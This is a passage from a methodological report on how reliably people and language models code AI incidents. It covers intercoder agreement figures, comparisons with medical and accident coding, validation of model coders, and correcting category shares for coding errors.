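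Other studies have tested related tasks. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked raters whether incidents matched a precisely worded question, such as one about injuries from self-driving vehicles. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, tested a form for reporting attacks on AI systems. *Farsight* (2024) covers harms that people imagined while designing AI applications, and *HarmPot* (2024) covers the potential of social media posts to cause harm offline. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored published evaluations on how fully they cover seven kinds of social impact.

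| Study | Coders | Cases | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two team members | 150 of 1,331 incidents | Harm category; failure mode; worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Two authors | 139 of 695 incidents | Failure modes; autonomy level | Kappa 0.74–0.93; 0.95 |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | Two researchers | 150 incidents | Codes later merged into 23 failure modes | Kappa 0.84 |
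| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Five engineers, then a second labelling | 31 of 156 incidents | Four root causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | The author and an outside engineer | 20 incidents | Six classes, five of them in the sample | Kappa 1.00 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Three raters (vehicles), four (chatbots) | A sample for each question | Does the incident match the question? | Mean kappa 0.56; 0.68 |
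| Bieringer and colleagues | Three authors | Five incidents | Open tags on a form | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |
| *Farsight* | Seven recruited raters, three per harm | 895 imagined harms | Likelihood; severity | Mean weighted kappa 0.14; 0.09 |
| *HarmPot* | Three annotators | About 500 texts in the first round | Magnitude of potential harm | 0.25, then 0.53 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | 16 volunteers, in varying pairs | 390 judgements | How fully a report covers a topic | Alpha 0.75; 0.83 |

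Only Jiao and colleagues give a chance-corrected figure for agreement on types of harm in real incidents. The rest of the table mostly covers causes, severity or relevance.

The high kappas come largely from people who had practised together. The two authors who coded the agent incidents revised their codebook more than sixteen times, and after each revision they recoded a subset of 200 incidents. They then divided the remaining 556 incidents between them, so only one person coded each. The 0.84 for compound systems came only after two rounds of reconciliation.

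The figures for inference services are slightly inconsistent. The paper reports about 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, but 90% agreement across four categories would produce a kappa of at most about 0.87. The labels probably matched on 29 of the 31 incidents, or 94% (author's calculation). The paper's interval for kappa is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00, because there are so few cases.

*Evaluation Blindness* used a coder who hadn't written the categories, which is rarer and more valuable. An engineer at Meta labeled 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels and matched all of them, including four the engineer had marked as ambiguous. One of these was a chatbot's invented legal citations, which could count as either hallucination or legal liability. The result is encouraging, but a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%, or a kappa of about 0.79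 (author's calculation).

The recruited raters in *Farsight* were outsiders too, and they hardly agreed. They responded to the statements "this harm is likely to happen" and "this harm is severe" on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The kappas were 0.14 and 0.09, close to what chance alone would produce. Low agreement is unsurprising, since nobody can look up the severity of something that hasn't happened, but it means that rankings of future AI harms may be unreliable if they are based on averaging a few people's ratings.

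Raters can disagree even on a narrow question. When Mengesha and colleagues asked about injuries from self-driving vehicles, the raters' mean kappa was 0.67 on whether an incident involved the right subject, 0.80 on whether it involved the right kind of event, and 0.56 on the combined decision. An incident has to meet both criteria to count, so doubt about either one can split the raters. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because so few people took part.

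*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to label which work tasks each incident involved. Two researchers then recorded whether they agreed with the model's labels for 100 incidents. Their kappa was high, at 0.89, but they would probably have agreed less if each had labelled the incidents without seeing the model's answers.

### Taxonomies without an agreement figure

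Most AI taxonomies seem to have no published figure for agreement between coders. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 74 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository include one, but the repository doesn't require it. In December 2025, the repository added the scheme from Li and colleagues, whose account of the coding includes no agreement figure. CSET, AIAAIC and the MIT repository haven't published one for their own coding either.

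In some cases the data needed to measure agreement already exist. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analysed 816 expert annotations from AIAAC's work in March and April 2024. Each record identifies the annotator and the incident, so anyone with the file could calculate alpha for the incidents that several experts annotated. Vei and colleagues instead deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random and found that the harm categories with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a handful of annotations, but it doesn't test agreement, because random deletion leaves much the same mix of opinions.

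Vei and colleagues also cite Paeth and colleagues for the claim that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. Paeth and colleagues describe variation between annotators and uncertainty about severity, but they don't report a comparison of severity ratings, so the claim isn't a measured result.

### Causes of death and hospital diagnoses

Coders of death certificates disagree on many cases, even though they follow detailed international rules and often have years of experience. In a Dutch study published in 2010, Harteloh, de Bruin and Kardaun had four coders independently recode 10,833 certificates, and all four agreed on the underlying cause for 78% of them. Agreement was above 90% for major causes such as cancers and heart attacks, but below 70% for chronic conditions such as diabetes, which often appear on a certificate alongside other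 diseases.

Hospital diagnoses show how much agreement depends on the level of detail. In a 2008 German study, Stausberg and colleagues asked medical managers and professional coders to choose the main diagnosis from patients' discharge letters.

| Coders | Kappa for the full ICD-10 code | Kappa for the ICD-10 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical managers | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Professional coders | 0.42 | 0.72 |

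The professionals did better on the full codes, but their experience made almost no difference at the level of ICD-10's about twenty chapters. Coders who disagreed on the exact diagnosis often chose the same broad group of diseases.

Jiao and colleagues' alpha of 0.67 for AI failure modes is ordinary compared with professional coders' agreement on chapters. Chapters are a fairer comparison than individual codes, on which the coders reached only 0.42, because the coders were choosing among thousands of codes and Jiao and colleagues had roughly a dozen failure modes.

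### The dispute over DSM-5

Psychiatrists have long argued about how much agreement is enough. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in 2013, it ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, four hours to two weeks apart. Regier and colleagues reported the kappas for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was a respectable 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

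The statistician Helena Kraemer and others involved in the trials had argued in 2012 that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed out that many diagnoses elsewhere in medicine do no better when a second doctor examines the patient afresh. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on the third edition, and two colleagues objected that this lowered the standard earlier editions had set.

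Comparing psychiatry with the rest of medicine is reasonable, but a kappa of 0.28 is still too low for some uses. Two clinics whose doctors agree that little could report quite different rates of depression in similar patients. When Regier and colleagues published the results, they called kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable".

The testing method explains part of the gap between the editions. In 2015, Chmielewski and colleagues tried two methods on diagnoses from the fourth edition. The mean kappa was 0.80 when the second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview. It fell to 0.47 when the second clinician held a new interview, because patients describe themselves differently on different days and clinicians ask different follow-up questions.

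In tests on AI incidents, both coders normally read the same file, as in the recording method. Two databases that each collected their own news reports about an event would probably agree less than these tests suggest. To find out whether two databases are comparable, an analyst should have each team gather its own sources for the same sample of events, then compare the codes.

### Coding the causes of accidents

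The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is perhaps the system most similar to the AI failure taxonomies. Investigators use it to sort the causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, from the operator's acts up to supervision and the organisation.

The evidence on HFACS is mixed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in 2015 and found acceptable agreement in most of them, with higher agreement when coders had more training. Ergai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016, after 125 safety professionals had attended a two-day workshop and sorted 95 causes from real accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS and took part in both studies. Olsen and Shorrock tested a version adapted for the Australian Defence Force at an air traffic control unit and reported in 2010 that agreement was low for both the detailed descriptors and the broader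 categories.

Training may account for some of this, but the tasks also differed. The professionals in the workshop study only had to label causes that someone had already picked out. The coders at the air traffic control unit worked from incident reports and had to find the causes first. If one coder notices a tired controller and another notices a badly designed procedure, they will choose different labels even if they understand every category the same way.

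AI incident coders usually identify failures and label them in one step. If coders first listed the failures they saw in the file, agreed on a list, and then labeled each failure independently, a team could tell whether its coders disagreed about what happened or about what to call it.

### Why coders disagree

Vague or overlapping categories probably account for much of the disagreement about failure modes. Jiao and colleagues found the lowest agreement at boundaries between categories where one incident can fit both definitions. The *HarmPot* team found that agreement on the magnitude of potential harm rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after it merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, and clarified its guidelines. The clearer guidelines and the practice annotators had gained in the meantime may have mattered more than the merger, because the merged categories described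 people, not the amount of harm.

Thin case reports are a more complicated explanation for disagreement. They left Jiao and colleagues unable to assign an individual-level harm to 112 of their incidents. The team had already excluded incidents whose reports lacked the detail needed to code a harm and a failure mode, so agreement across everything that journalists report would probably be lower. The high kappa in *Compound AI System Reliability* also fits this explanation, since the paper includes only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis.

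Missing information probably affects the coding of technical causes most. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), Pittaras and McGregor expected GMF coders to identify a system's purpose from news reports with little speculation, but suggested that they look at how others had labelled similar incidents when coding the technology and the cause of failure. Consulting earlier labels is practical, but it can raise agreement without adding evidence, because later coders may copy earlier mistakes.

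Longer reports wouldn't remove all the disagreement, and some might create more. The Dutch coders agreed less often on certificates that listed more diseases. Similarly, a short summary of the Kenwood false alarm points to MIT's 7.3 (lack of robustness), and only the full timeline makes 5.1 (overreliance) a serious alternative. Even a complete report would leave some facts uncertain. As Paeth and colleagues point out, saying that an AI system caused a harm means saying that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe that.

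That leaves real differences of judgement, which are easiest to see in severity ratings. Two people can agree on every fact about a humiliating fake image and still disagree about whether the harm is moderate or severe. The *Farsight* ratings are consistent with this, though vague wording and the lack of a real event could have produced the same result.

Differences in knowledge can look like differences of judgement. Bieringer and colleagues reported that their three coders disagreed most about the fields for harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They concluded that coders need guidelines. Training might well reduce disagreements that come from gaps in knowledge, but it would be wrong to use it to remove honest differences in values.

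Carelessness can also look like a difference of judgement, and having people code the same cases twice helps to separate the two. When the Dutch coders recoded certificates later, they matched their own earlier choices 89% of the time on average, so part of the disagreement came from individual coders being inconsistent. Two people coding AI incidents have a stable difference of opinion if one always chooses 5.1 for cases like Kenwood and the other always chooses 7.3, but if both switch back and forth, they need a clearer rule or more time. No AI incident project seems to have published a repeat test of this kind.

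A small experiment could distinguish whether coders disagree because reports are thin, definitions are vague, or their judgements differ. A database's editors could have four groups of new coders classify the same 100 incidents, then do it again a month later. Two groups would read short summaries and two would read the full files. In each pair, one group would use the old definitions and the other would use revised ones. Higher agreement with the full files would suggest that thin reports were a cause, and higher agreement with the revised definitions would suggest that vagueness was. Disagreements that remained despite both changes and reappeared a month later would most likely be differences of judgement.

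Until someone runs such a test, the best guess is that unclear boundaries cause most of the disagreement about failure modes, and that judgement matters more for severity. Another round of work on definitions is therefore worth spending money on for failure modes, but for severity it may be better to spend it on asking more people.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers don't want annotators to settle their differences. After holding focus groups on why annotators disagreed, the *HarmPot* team decided to publish each annotator's labels rather than push for higher agreement. Aroyo and colleagues went further in 2023 with DICES, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. They had more than a hundred people rate the safety of each conversation in a subset of 350, and kept every rating along with information about the rater's background.

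The argument for this is that a single label hides who disagreed. If 20% of raters find a chatbot's reply dangerous, they might be guessing or might belong to a group that recognises an insult or threat the others have missed. A majority vote labels the reply "safe" in both cases, so nobody can tell from the label which one occurred. The argument is strong for evaluations, such as judgements of severity or offensiveness. It is much weaker for facts, such as whether police handcuffed a student, because if two coders disagree, one of them is wrong.

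Anyone who publishes a count still needs a rule for combining the coders' judgments. Suppose three coders judge whether each of 100 incidents involved malicious use. All three say yes to 40 incidents, two say yes to 15, one says yes to 20, and none says yes to the other 25.

| Rule | Malicious incidents |
|---|---|
| All three coders must say yes | 40 |
| At least two must say yes | 55 |
| Average of the three coders' totals | 57 |
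| One yes is enough | 75 |

The published total can nearly double depending on the rule used to calculate it, even if no coder changes an answer. Publishing the individual codes doesn't remove this problem, because readers who want a total must also choose a rule, and they may choose different ones.

Rules for combining annotators' choices can also hide disagreement. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method for anticipating AI harms in which each annotator reads a short scenario and picks up to two harms. The method keeps every harm that at least half the annotators chose. If no harm reaches half, it keeps the most popular one and any others within five percentage points of it. A scenario that completely divided the annotators can therefore get a label that looks as firm as one they all chose. That may be fine for brainstorming, but a statistic based on these labels would hide the cases that most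 need a second look.

Vei and colleagues count annotations rather than incidents, so an incident that five experts annotated can add five to a category's total, while an incident with one annotator adds only one. Dividing each annotation's count by the number of people who annotated the incident would give every incident the same weight and keep the disagreement in the data.

The most practical compromise for an incident database is to choose the counting rule before anyone sees the totals, and to publish the strictest and loosest totals next to the main one. In the example above, the database would report 55 malicious incidents, with a range from 40 to 75. A regulator deciding whether malicious use outweighs accidents would then know that the answer depends on the 35 incidents on which the coders disagreed.

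## Using language models as coders

According to the OECD, its monitor screens about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps at most a few dozen as incidents or hazards. Few organisations could pay two people to code that much news. Mylius, who built the tool behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker, gives two reasons for using a language model instead: the number of reports could grow dramatically, and a model can recode old incidents whenever someone adopts a new taxonomy. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

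Language models misapply definitions just as people do, but when one model codes everything, its mistake about a category affects codes throughout the database. If ten volunteers split the work, one volunteer's mistake would affect only about a tenth of the codes.

### From news report to stored code

In a typical pipeline, software sends the model the text of the news reports and a prompt containing the codebook. The model returns a label, a short reason and sometimes a confidence rating. The software stores this output, and people spot-check some of it.

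The tracker's tool, as Mylius described it in April 2025, called the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned codes from MIT's taxonomies. In the second, it rated the severity of the harms using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. This keeps dramatic journalism from influencing the ratings, but the second call can't rate a harm that the first one missed.

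The OECD's pipeline has a similar weak point. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. Checking the published incidents won't reveal which events were wrongly discarded, so someone has to read a sample of the discarded ones. The monitor also generates an event's summary and harm types only once, when it adds the event. In a case like Kenwood, later reports that the student was in therapy wouldn't change how the event was coded.

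Stored reasons help people trace errors, and Mylius reports that they usually make the flaw in a classification understandable. But a model can give a fluent reason for a wrong label, and the OECD monitor's justifications for Kenwood contradicted one another. Confidence ratings need to be tested separately, because they are useful only if high-confidence codes are right more often than the others. In the tracker, these ratings reflect whether the reports contained enough information.

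Prompts have to be quite explicit. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to classify 17 incidents, and the model sometimes returned categories that weren't in the taxonomy. Numbered steps in the prompt made it follow the instructions more closely, and worked examples brought its answers closer to the manual codes. Software can easily reject categories that aren't in the taxonomy but can't detect when a valid one is assigned to the wrong incident.

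### The tracker's spot-checks and pilot study

In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the language model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. Some ratings differed by much more. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms than for harms measured in numbers, such as financial loss.

The estimate is rough, and its meaning depends on what counts as an error. The tool rated each incident on ten types of harm. If the 20% refers to incidents with at least one wrong rating, as few as 2% of all ratings might be wrong. If it refers to ratings of each incident's most serious harm, a chart of severe incidents could be very inaccurate. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

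The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies. They used the same instructions as the model and only the reports in the database, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with these labels, using exact matches for unordered categories and quadratic weighted kappa for the two ordered scales.

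| Taxonomy | Ratings | Agreement between the two experts | Models against the consensus, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several matched or beat the experts' figure |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Much worse, with four of the eight below zero |
| MIT causal | 30 | Measured by exact match | All eight beat the experts' figure |
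| MIT domain | 10 | Measured by exact match | Most were close to the experts' figure |
| MIT subdomain | 10 | Measured by exact match | Some fell short by about one incident |

The models did worst on the EU AI Act levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the models had trouble telling the levels apart and that the experts' figure was relatively high. Of the errors, 43% were too high and 57% were too low. The levels also depend on what a system is for and what the law says about that use, and a news report about an accident may not cover these.

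Ten incidents are too few to choose between models that score similarly. If a model matches the consensus on 8 of 10, its true rate could be from 44% to 97% (author's calculation). The sample included at least one incident from each of MIT's seven domains, but it could cover at most 10 of the 24 subdomains. The 100 severity ratings came from the same ten incidents, so they contain less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. The tracker has since expanded from 10 types of harm to 13, and the pilot has no results for the new ones, which include psychological harm and child sexual exploitation.

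The researchers then tried to fix the EU AI Act problem. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons, especially where a rating differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five included, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' figure on every taxonomy. But they tested it on the same ten incidents that the clarifications were based on, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would do on new incidents.

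Choosing the best of several prompts on a small sample also favors prompts that score well by chance. Suppose six prompts would each get 60% of incidents right in the long run. Each has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right. The chance that at least one of the six does so is about 67% if their errors are independent, and lower if they fail on the same incidents (author's calculation).

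*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* has the same weakness. Its researchers tested their prompt on 100 incidents, refined it, and reported that kappa rose to 0.97 when they retested it on the same 100. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the problem and plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for later tests.

### Comparing a model with a consensus

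According to a note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The same claim appears beside the chart of counts over time in the initiative's *incident timeline*. The tracker's main page is worded more cautiously and says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

The claim compares two different quantities. A single expert makes careless mistakes, and discussion removes many of them, so the consensus answers used to judge the model contain fewer mistakes than the answers used to judge each expert.

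Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of incidents, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of incidents, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. They then discuss the other 32% and settle nearly all of them correctly, which makes their consensus 95% accurate. A model that is right on 70% of incidents will match this consensus on 68% of them, as often as the experts initially agreed with each other, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than either expert (author's calculation).

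| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 68% |
| Model with the consensus | 68% |
| Model with one expert | 62% |
| One expert with the consensus, on average | 84% |

The fair comparison is between the first and third rows, where the model does worse. Comparing the second and fourth rows would be unfair to the model because the experts wrote the consensus themselves. To solve this, the analyst could compare both the model and a third expert who took no part in the discussion with the consensus.

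The experts' agreement on severity was also a low standard for the models to meet. Their kappa was 0.31, so a model that matches them may still be too unreliable for ranking harms. The models met the standard on severity, where the experts agreed less, and missed it on the EU AI Act levels, where the experts agreed more. Part of that difference is probably due to the lower standard for severity rather than to how well the models coded.

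Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made the fairer comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. Three PhD students and 13 models coded every text using the same codebook, and the students didn't discuss any cases. The researchers then compared each model with individual students.

In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven studies, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. This is good evidence that recent models can code about as reliably as careful people working only from a codebook. But the students had no training or pilot round, so an experienced team might have agreed more, and news files about AI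 incidents may be harder to code than these texts. However, in a small test on AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found that a model's agreement with individual raters fell within the range of the raters' agreement with one another.

A better codebook helped both students and language models. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions, so a team that switches to a cheaper model may find that it can't follow the same codebook.

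### Repeated runs and panels of models

Developers of model coders report three kinds of agreement, and each one misses a different kind of error.

| Question | Test | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model repeat itself? | Run the same prompt on the same incidents again | Mistakes it makes every time |
| Do different models agree? | Give them all the same prompt and incidents | Mistakes they share |
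| Does the model agree with people? | Compare it with labels from people who haven't seen its answers | Mistakes the people make too |

In the tracker's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer across three runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the experts' figure on severity. Repeatability therefore wouldn't have been a good guide to which model agreed best with the reviewers.

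In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers describe with those in MIT's repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. To make their codes more stable, they had GPT-4o classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice.

If a model chooses a category in 80% of runs, it will choose it at least twice in three runs about 90% of the time. Taking a majority vote therefore makes the model's choice more consistent, which is useful if the category is right but also makes mistakes more consistent. If the three runs produce three different categories, there is no majority, so a codebook that uses this method should specify how to handle the incident.

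Rao and colleagues also compared the model's classifications with human ones. The model's labels matched manual labels for 84% of a sample of 50 developer-reported risks. On MIT's repository, they matched the human code for 83% of risks. The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and gives all categories equal weight, was 81%. Most mismatches involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures, where the definitions overlap. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these weren't errors, which is plausible, especially as only one person had coded each risk in the repository. But the tests used short descriptions of risks, so they don't show how accurately the model classified the 869 incidents.

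A panel of different models seems like a better safeguard against errors than repeated runs of one model. If three models are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Language models' errors partly overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models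 become more capable. A panel of the best available models may therefore offer less protection against coding errors than its size suggests.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "about 50%" would also have strongly correlated errors, since their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes.

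Disagreement within a panel of models is still a useful warning. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts that didn't. The researchers suggest sending the texts that split the models to human reviewers, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) similarly treats agreement among three models as a sign of confidence. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the unanimous cases, because any mistakes shared by all the models will be among them.

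### Prompts, model updates and breaks in series

Rewording a prompt can alter the counts even when its meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), results from a version of the prompt with its clauses rearranged differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other equivalent wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this sensitivity mainly in tasks that require interpretation, so wording probably affects the coding of an incident's severity more than the coding of its country.

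*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the definition in the prompt or a default one. Three models labelled texts under competing definitions of six concepts, such as protest and terrorism, and then under paraphrases of a single definition. Changing the definition altered 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as paraphrasing it, so the models were using the definitions. However, paraphrasing alone still changed 1.4% to 22.2% of labels.

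Their protest data also show what can happen when a database changes its model. All three models labelled the same 3,249 texts.

| Share of texts labelled as protests | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition requiring at least three participants | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| The broadest definition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

If a database using the first definition switched from Qwen to Sonnet, its protest count would become 2.4 times as large with no change in the texts or the codebook. Under the broadest definition, the count would rise by only 9%. Each model change therefore requires a separate comparability ratio for every category.

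In some databases, the model that codes the reports can change without anyone deciding to change it. In 2025, the tracker's tool used the "latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so a new release could have changed the coder partway through a series. It is better to name the models used, as the OECD does. The OECD's 2024 change of method also changed the coder, from older machine-learning techniques to language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify every report with its new model and prompts. It should keep the old codes, since a transition table needs both the old and the new ones.

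*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and prompt. These records may not be enough to reproduce the labels if the model's provider later withdraws it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep them. When Mamaev and colleagues reran two such models on a different platform, about 99% of the labels stayed the same.

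The number of cases sent in one request can also affect the labels. Mamaev and colleagues gave Sonnet up to 50 texts at a time. On short claims that might be fake news, it often gave a whole batch the same label. When they reran one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Sending one incident per request should prevent this, though it costs more.

### When people review a model's answer

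People tend to accept the labels they are shown, so asking a person to approve each of a model's labels may not catch its errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this *anchoring* with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and others without.

GPT-4's suggestions changed which themes the workers chose but didn't save them time. A majority of the workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without seeing its suggestions, and 81% to 87% after seeing them. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 with the suggestions.

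Agreement measured after people have seen the model's answer isn't independent evidence, though experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, and some of the suggestions may have been improvements. Rao and colleagues found 84% agreement between the model's labels and separately made ones, but when they reviewed the model's classifications across the finished catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% wrong. Anchoring could explain part of the gap, but they had also cleaned the catalogue in between, and a reviewer may accept any defensible category.

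*WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses a better order, in which annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's answer. The model can then help find things people missed, and the original human labels remain available for measuring agreement.

### A validation procedure

The team should first fix everything that could affect the codes: the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the codebook and the saved reports. It should also decide how accurate the model has to be for the planned use before seeing the results, because afterward it will be tempted to choose a standard the model meets.

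Next, the team divides its human-coded incidents into a development set and a test set. It can revise the prompt using the development set as often as it likes, but should use the test set only after the prompt is final. If the model fails the test and the team revises the prompt again, it needs new test incidents. The team should not publish the test labels until testing is over, because a future model could be trained on them.

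At least two people, and preferably three, should code the test incidents blind, from exactly the text the model receives. Before any discussion, the team compares the model's labels with each person's, and each person's labels with the others'. Consensus labels agreed afterwards are still useful for estimating how often the model is right.

The test set needs enough incidents from every category. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), for example, used GPT-4 Turbo to code how people had responded to the harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, and checked 200 of them, 20 for each type of response. The model was 87% accurate on the responses and 79% accurate on who was responsible for them. But the 87% is an average, so the model could still usually get one type of response wrong.

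For the tracker, sampling 50 incidents from each of MIT's seven domains would give 350 incidents, or 700 codings if two people coded each one. If the model were right on 40 of the 50 in one domain, the estimated range for its true precision there would be 66% to 90% (author's calculation). With only 20 incidents per domain, the same success rate would give a range of 56% to 94%. The team should report precision and sensitivity for each domain, and weight the overall figures because rare domains are overrepresented in the sample. The sample should also include some incidents that the pipeline discarded.

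After any change to the model, prompt or codebook, the team should run the old and new versions on the same incidents and publish a transition table. The team also needs new human labels from time to time, even if the pipeline has not changed, because a model that coded the incidents of 2024 well may never have been tested on the kinds of incident that journalists report in 2027.

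## Turning codes into counts and trends

A team that has tested its coders knows their *sensitivity* for each category (the share of true members they place in it) and their *specificity* (the share of non-members they keep out). Suppose that for fraud these are 0.80 and 0.95, and that 5% of the incidents in a database are actually fraud. Although the coders are fairly good, they will label 8.75% of the incidents as fraud.

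If 100 of the 2,000 incidents in a database are fraud, and coders find 80 of them but also wrongly label 5% of the other 1,900 as fraud, the published count will be 175. More than half of those (95) would not be fraud.

| | True share | Specificity | Rightly included | Wrongly included | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.95 | 80 | 95 | 8.75% |
| Fraud doubles | 10% | 0.95 | 160 | 90 | 12.5% |
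| Coders become less strict | 5% | 0.90 | 80 | 190 | 13.5% |

When fraud doubles, the observed share rises by only 43%, because the number of wrongly included incidents doesn't grow with it. If fraud stays the same but specificity falls to 0.90, the observed share rises by 54%. A reader who saw only the published shares would think fraud had grown more when the coders' habits changed slightly than when fraud actually doubled.

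The general formula is:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With these error rates, missed and wrongly included cases cancel out when a category's true share is 20%. Measured shares are too high for rarer categories and too low for more common ones, so a chart of shares makes the categories look more alike than they are. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, the classifier missed 11 of the 63 flawed add-ons in its test set. Correcting for its errors moved the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the true share was close to the point where that classifier's errors cancel out.

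Rare categories need extremely high specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up 0.1% of a platform. Even if a model wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags will be wrong.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the same errors recur in every batch. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 44,940 severity ratings from MIT's AI Incident Tracker to suggest which types of harm deserve closer attention. If the tracker's language model consistently overrates one type of harm, another 44,940 ratings would contain the same error.

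### Correcting a share for known errors

The usual correction reverses this arithmetic. It comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease. Their formula is:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

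For the fraud example, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 0.05, which is the true share. The numerator removes the 5% that the coders would count as fraud even if there were none, and the denominator scales up the remainder.

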